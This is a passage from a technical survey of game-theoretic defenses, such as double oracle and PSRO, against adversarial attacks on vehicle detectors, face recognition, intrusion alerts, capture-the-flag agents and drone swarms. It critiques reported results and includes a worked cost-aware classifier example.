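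In a driving simulator, four patch attacks reduced an undefended vehicle detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding objects and outlining them accurately, from 81 to between 28 and 39. With a moving camera as the defense, the score was 83 without an attack and 82 to 83 under each attack, but none of the four attacks targeted the camera's movements. In a test on classifying 3D objects, Yang and colleagues designed an adaptive attack against the whole system. It succeeded 29% of the time, compared with less than 5% for attacks that ignored the movement. Against the best competing defense in that test, the adaptive attack succeeded 45% of the time.

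One face-recognition test compares learned movement with random movement. A defender who looks from a random angle is playing a mixed strategy over viewpoints, and the attacker's best response is a pattern that works on average over those angles. With random movement, three ordinary attacks succeeded 4% to 8% of the time, but an attack tuned for many angles succeeded 77% of the time. With learned movement and a network that combines the views, that attack succeeded 7% of the time. Adaptive attacks on the full system succeeded 7% of the time when the attacker tried to impersonate someone else and 14% when the attacker tried to evade recognition. These rates come from 100 pairs of faces, so the standard errors are about 3 points.

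Liu and colleagues supply options for the attacker and a set of payoffs, and Yang and colleagues supply options for the defender, but neither team computed an equilibrium. Yang and colleagues generated their training patches once, before training the movement policy, so their method computes only a single response by the defender. A double-oracle run would next tune a patch against the learned movements, train a new movement policy against both the old and new patches, and keep every patch and policy on the lists.

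### What an entry in the table costs

Physical payoffs are slow to measure. With 400 attempts per entry, the standard error is at most 2.5 points. A ten-round run with 121 entries would need 48,400 attempts, and if each attempt on a real robot took two minutes, filling the table would take 67 days of uninterrupted work. Twenty attempts per entry would cut this to about 81 hours, but the standard error could be as high as 11 points. Every round would also require printing or painting the new pattern.

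Simulation avoids most physical testing but introduces an unknown error. Like sampling error, this weakens the guarantee, so a ten-point gap between simulator and road could turn a guaranteed 40% into 50%. Measuring the gap requires physical trials, though testing a few dozen well-chosen entries of the payoff matrix may be enough for a rough estimate.

The image-classifier experiments closest to double oracle all used stored images, and Yang and colleagues worked in simulation. None of this work tested a fielded sensor, so it provides no direct evidence about how an equilibrium defense would perform on one.

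### Security games with a record

Double oracle has a better record in security problems whose payoffs take little computation to simulate. The original problem, a robot avoiding hidden sensors, was one of these, and researchers have since used double oracle and PSRO for simulated network defense.

Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) applied double oracle to alert prioritization in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*. Intrusion and fraud detectors raise far more alerts than analysts can check, and most are false. If the analysts always check alerts in the same order, an attacker can choose attacks whose alerts come last, so the defender should randomize. In each period of the game, the defender divides an investigation budget among types of alert, and the attacker chooses a set of attacks within a separate budget. An attack fails if the analysts check any alert it raised. The payoff is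 the total damage from undetected attacks, with later damage discounted. The attacker sees all the alerts and knows the defender's mixed strategy, but not the pure strategy drawn from it.

Both oracles are neural networks that learn by trial and error. The space of policies is infinite, so Tong and colleagues could not guarantee that the method would stop, but in their experiments it stopped in fewer than 15 rounds. They tested it on a fraud detector and on Suricata, an open-source intrusion detection system, using recorded network data. They report that it led to smaller losses than other ways of ranking alerts, and that this held in nearly all cases even when some of their assumptions about the attacker were wrong.

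This game is easier than perception because the attacker has a known list of attack types, and the defender can estimate how often each type raises an alert by replaying it through the real detector. One of the approximations is also conservative, since it requires the attacker to stay within his budget only on average, which makes him stronger. But the attacker's oracle is still a trained network, so the computed loss may be too low, and the list can't include attack types that nobody has recorded.

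### Capture the flag with restricted views

*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* describes a game about what a team can observe, in which two attackers try to reach flags on a street map while two defenders try to intercept them. All defenders follow one fixed rule, such as walking towards the nearest attacker. The defending side chooses which part of the map each defender can see, and hiding some streets changes what a defender does under that rule. With 200 locations and two defenders, there are up to 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, combinations of views.

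The attackers choose from three movement rules: take the shortest path to a flag, steer around defenders, or plan a few steps ahead. Their oracle tries all three, so its best response is exact within this set. The defenders' oracle is a neural network that hides one location at a time and is trained from scratch in each round for up to a million steps.

In one run on a 12-location map with one player per side, both the shortest-path and the evasive attacker always capture the flag when the defender sees everything. The first learned view stops only the evasive attacker, so the value stays at 1 capture. The next stops only the shortest-path attacker, and mixing the two views lowers the value to 0.5. Two later views each stop both attackers, and the value drops to 0. Some of these views work because of a flaw in the defender's rule, which makes the defender stand still when no attacker is visible.

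On larger maps, the researchers drew ten random starting positions for each setting and averaged the number of captures, out of a possible two:

| Defenders' rule | Locations | Full view | Random views | Double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase the nearest attacker | 100 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Patrol near the flags | 100 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Patrol near the flags | 200 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 0.65 |

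The improvement over the full view is large, but the comparison favours the method. The full view is on the defenders' list from the start, so the computed value cannot be worse than that baseline, apart from sampling error. The random-view column is an average over 100 views, each played against the attackers' best rule. Comparing with the best mixture of those 100 views, which a linear program could find in seconds, would be a fairer test of whether the oracle is worth training. The results also vary a lot between starting positions, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 captures.

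The researchers call their result an empirical equilibrium because the trained oracle has no error bound. The missing bound matters less here than it would for a classifier, because the inexact oracle belongs to the defenders, so the attackers' best rule still gives a valid worst case over the three listed rules, up to sampling error.

A more serious limit is that there are only three attacker rules. On one 200-location map, captures at equilibrium fell from 2 to 0 by the end of the run, but they rose temporarily whenever a new attacker rule entered the game. The new rule always got the largest share of the attackers' mixture. The learned views had evidently specialized to the earlier rules. The researchers call this overfitting a critical limitation and leave tests against other attackers to future work.

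### A tenfold advantage that disappeared

*UC-PSRO*, a swarm-planning study by Jiang (2026), shows that problems can arise before any equilibrium computation starts. In its main scenario, 25 simulated drones (Blue) try to reach a target defended by three air-defense sites and three mobile interceptors (Red), while jammers cut the drones' communications. The mission succeeds if at least 30% of the original drones are at the target at the same time. A public US Air Force request for proposals motivated the scenario, but all of the scenario's ranges and probabilities are invented.

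Jiang ran PSRO for eight rounds and estimated each payoff from ten simulated missions. To test exploitability, Jiang froze a Blue policy and trained a new Red policy to beat it. In an early version, the Blue policy trained with PSRO looked about a tenth as exploitable as one trained against a fixed, scripted Red.

Both policies had learned to stay away from the target, and the apparent advantage came from small differences in how they did so. The reward penalized drones for being anywhere within Red's detection range and gave too little credit for progress on the mission, and the drones received no information about where the target was. Jiang then told the drones where the target was, limited the risk penalty to the range at which Red can shoot, and rewarded drones for being at the target. The share of drones required for success also dropped from 50% to 30%.

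After these changes, the trained Red policy earned an average reward of −0.39 (standard deviation 1.08) against the conventionally trained Blue policy and +0.24 (0.31) against the PSRO one. Lower is better for Blue, so the PSRO policy now looked slightly worse. Jiang treats the two as statistically indistinguishable. If the standard deviations are over the 20 test missions, as stated, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which suggests that this particular PSRO policy was more exploitable. It is weak evidence about the methods in general, because another training run might reverse the order. The Red policy also trained for only 80 updates, so longer training might expose larger weaknesses in either Blue policy.

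Under the corrected reward, the drones trained with PSRO still almost never completed the mission:

| Blue policy | Success, first set of runs | Success, second set of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 100% | not tested |
| Trained against scripted Red | 23–35% | 34–44% |
| Same, with growing communication failures in training | 35–62% | 71–89% |
| PSRO with adjustable mission priorities | 0–1% | 0% |

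The ranges cover different levels of communication failure at test time. PSRO is probably not the only cause of the result in the last row, since a policy trained with adjustable priorities but without PSRO did almost as badly. Jiang also evaluated a single trained policy, while double oracle returns a mixture over the whole list of policies. That list started with the hand-written controller, so a good mixture could have kept using it.

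An image classifier's payoff is easy to state because each answer is right or wrong. In a simulated battle, someone has to decide how much a lost drone, a delay or a reached target is worth. The equilibrium and the exploitability both depend on those choices, so exploitability can be low even when the payoff is wrong. Checking whether the policies complete the mission at all can reveal such an error.

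### When attack and defense cost money

Jiang also set Red's reward to the negative of Blue's, although real opponents rarely have exactly opposite aims. Printing a patch costs the attacker money without benefiting the defender, and a robust classifier makes more errors on unaltered images even if nobody attacks.

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, include such costs. The defender has an ordinary classifier and a robust one that is less accurate on unaltered inputs. The robust one is the better choice when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

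$$\rho^*=\frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{acc}}+\Delta_{\text{rob}}}$$

where Δ_acc is the accuracy it gives up on unaltered inputs and Δ_rob is what it gains on attacked ones. Using accuracies that Mądry and colleagues published for CIFAR-10, Samsinger and colleagues put this threshold at about 17%.

They then let the attacker decide whether to attack, with a cost per attempt and a reward per error. If attacking is worthwhile against the ordinary classifier but not against the robust one, and the attacker controls enough of the inputs, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players randomize. They expect the cost of an attack to be so low in practice that a rational attacker always attacks. They also expect attackers to control a small share of the inputs, perhaps 1%, in which case leaving the classifier undefended can be rational.

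The following made-up example shows what happens to the defender's guarantee. The attacker controls half of the inputs, and an attempt costs 80% of what an error earns him. The ordinary classifier is right on 95% of unaltered inputs and on none of the attacked ones. The robust one is right on 87% and 45%. The defender's accuracy is then:

| | No attacks | Half of the inputs attacked |
|---|---|---|
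| Ordinary classifier | 95% | 47.5% |
| Robust classifier | 87% | 66% |
| Equilibrium mixture | 91.4% | 55.7% |

In equilibrium, the defender uses the ordinary classifier with probability 5/9, so an attack succeeds 80% of the time and the attacker breaks even. The attacker alters 15% of all inputs, and the defender's accuracy is 80.7%. But if the attacker finds a cheaper method and attacks every input he controls, accuracy falls to 55.7%, whereas always using the robust classifier would have kept it at 66% or more. The equilibrium strategy would have the best worst case if the game were zero-sum, but here the defender's probabilities depend on the attacker's costs, which the defender can only guess.

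Costs do not always have this effect. Tong and colleagues treat them as budgets, so the payoff stays zero-sum and the guarantee covers every attacker who stays within his budget. A second way out applies when the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, and each player's spending depends only on his own choice. (This argument is a standard one about equivalent games, applied here to attack and defense.) Let L(f, a) be the damage, c_D(f) the defender's spending and c_A(a) the attacker's. The zero-sum game with payoff L + c_D − c_A has the same equilibria as the original one, because each player's own choice has no influence on the opponent's spending. Double oracle can therefore solve it with the usual linear program, and if its value is V, the defender's equilibrium mixture p guarantees

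$$L(p,a)+c_D(p)\;\le\;V+c_A(a)\quad\text{for every attack } a$$

The defender's total cost is at most V plus whatever the attacker spends, so an attacker with a larger budget can do more damage only by spending more. This guarantee doesn't cover the game of Samsinger and colleagues, because their attacker also earns a reward for attacking inputs that the classifier would have misclassified anyway. The attacker's gain therefore differs from the defender's loss by an amount that depends on both players' choices.

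Outside zero-sum games, it also matters whether the defender can commit first. Jiang suggests that a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds, may suit the swarm problem better. In the example above, a defender who publicly commits to using the ordinary classifier slightly less than 5/9 of the time makes every attack unprofitable. A rational attacker then stays away, and accuracy is about 91% instead of 80.7%. This plan also requires the defender to know the attacker's costs. If an attempt costs 70% of the reward instead of 80%, the attacker attacks every input under their control, and accuracy drops to about 56%.
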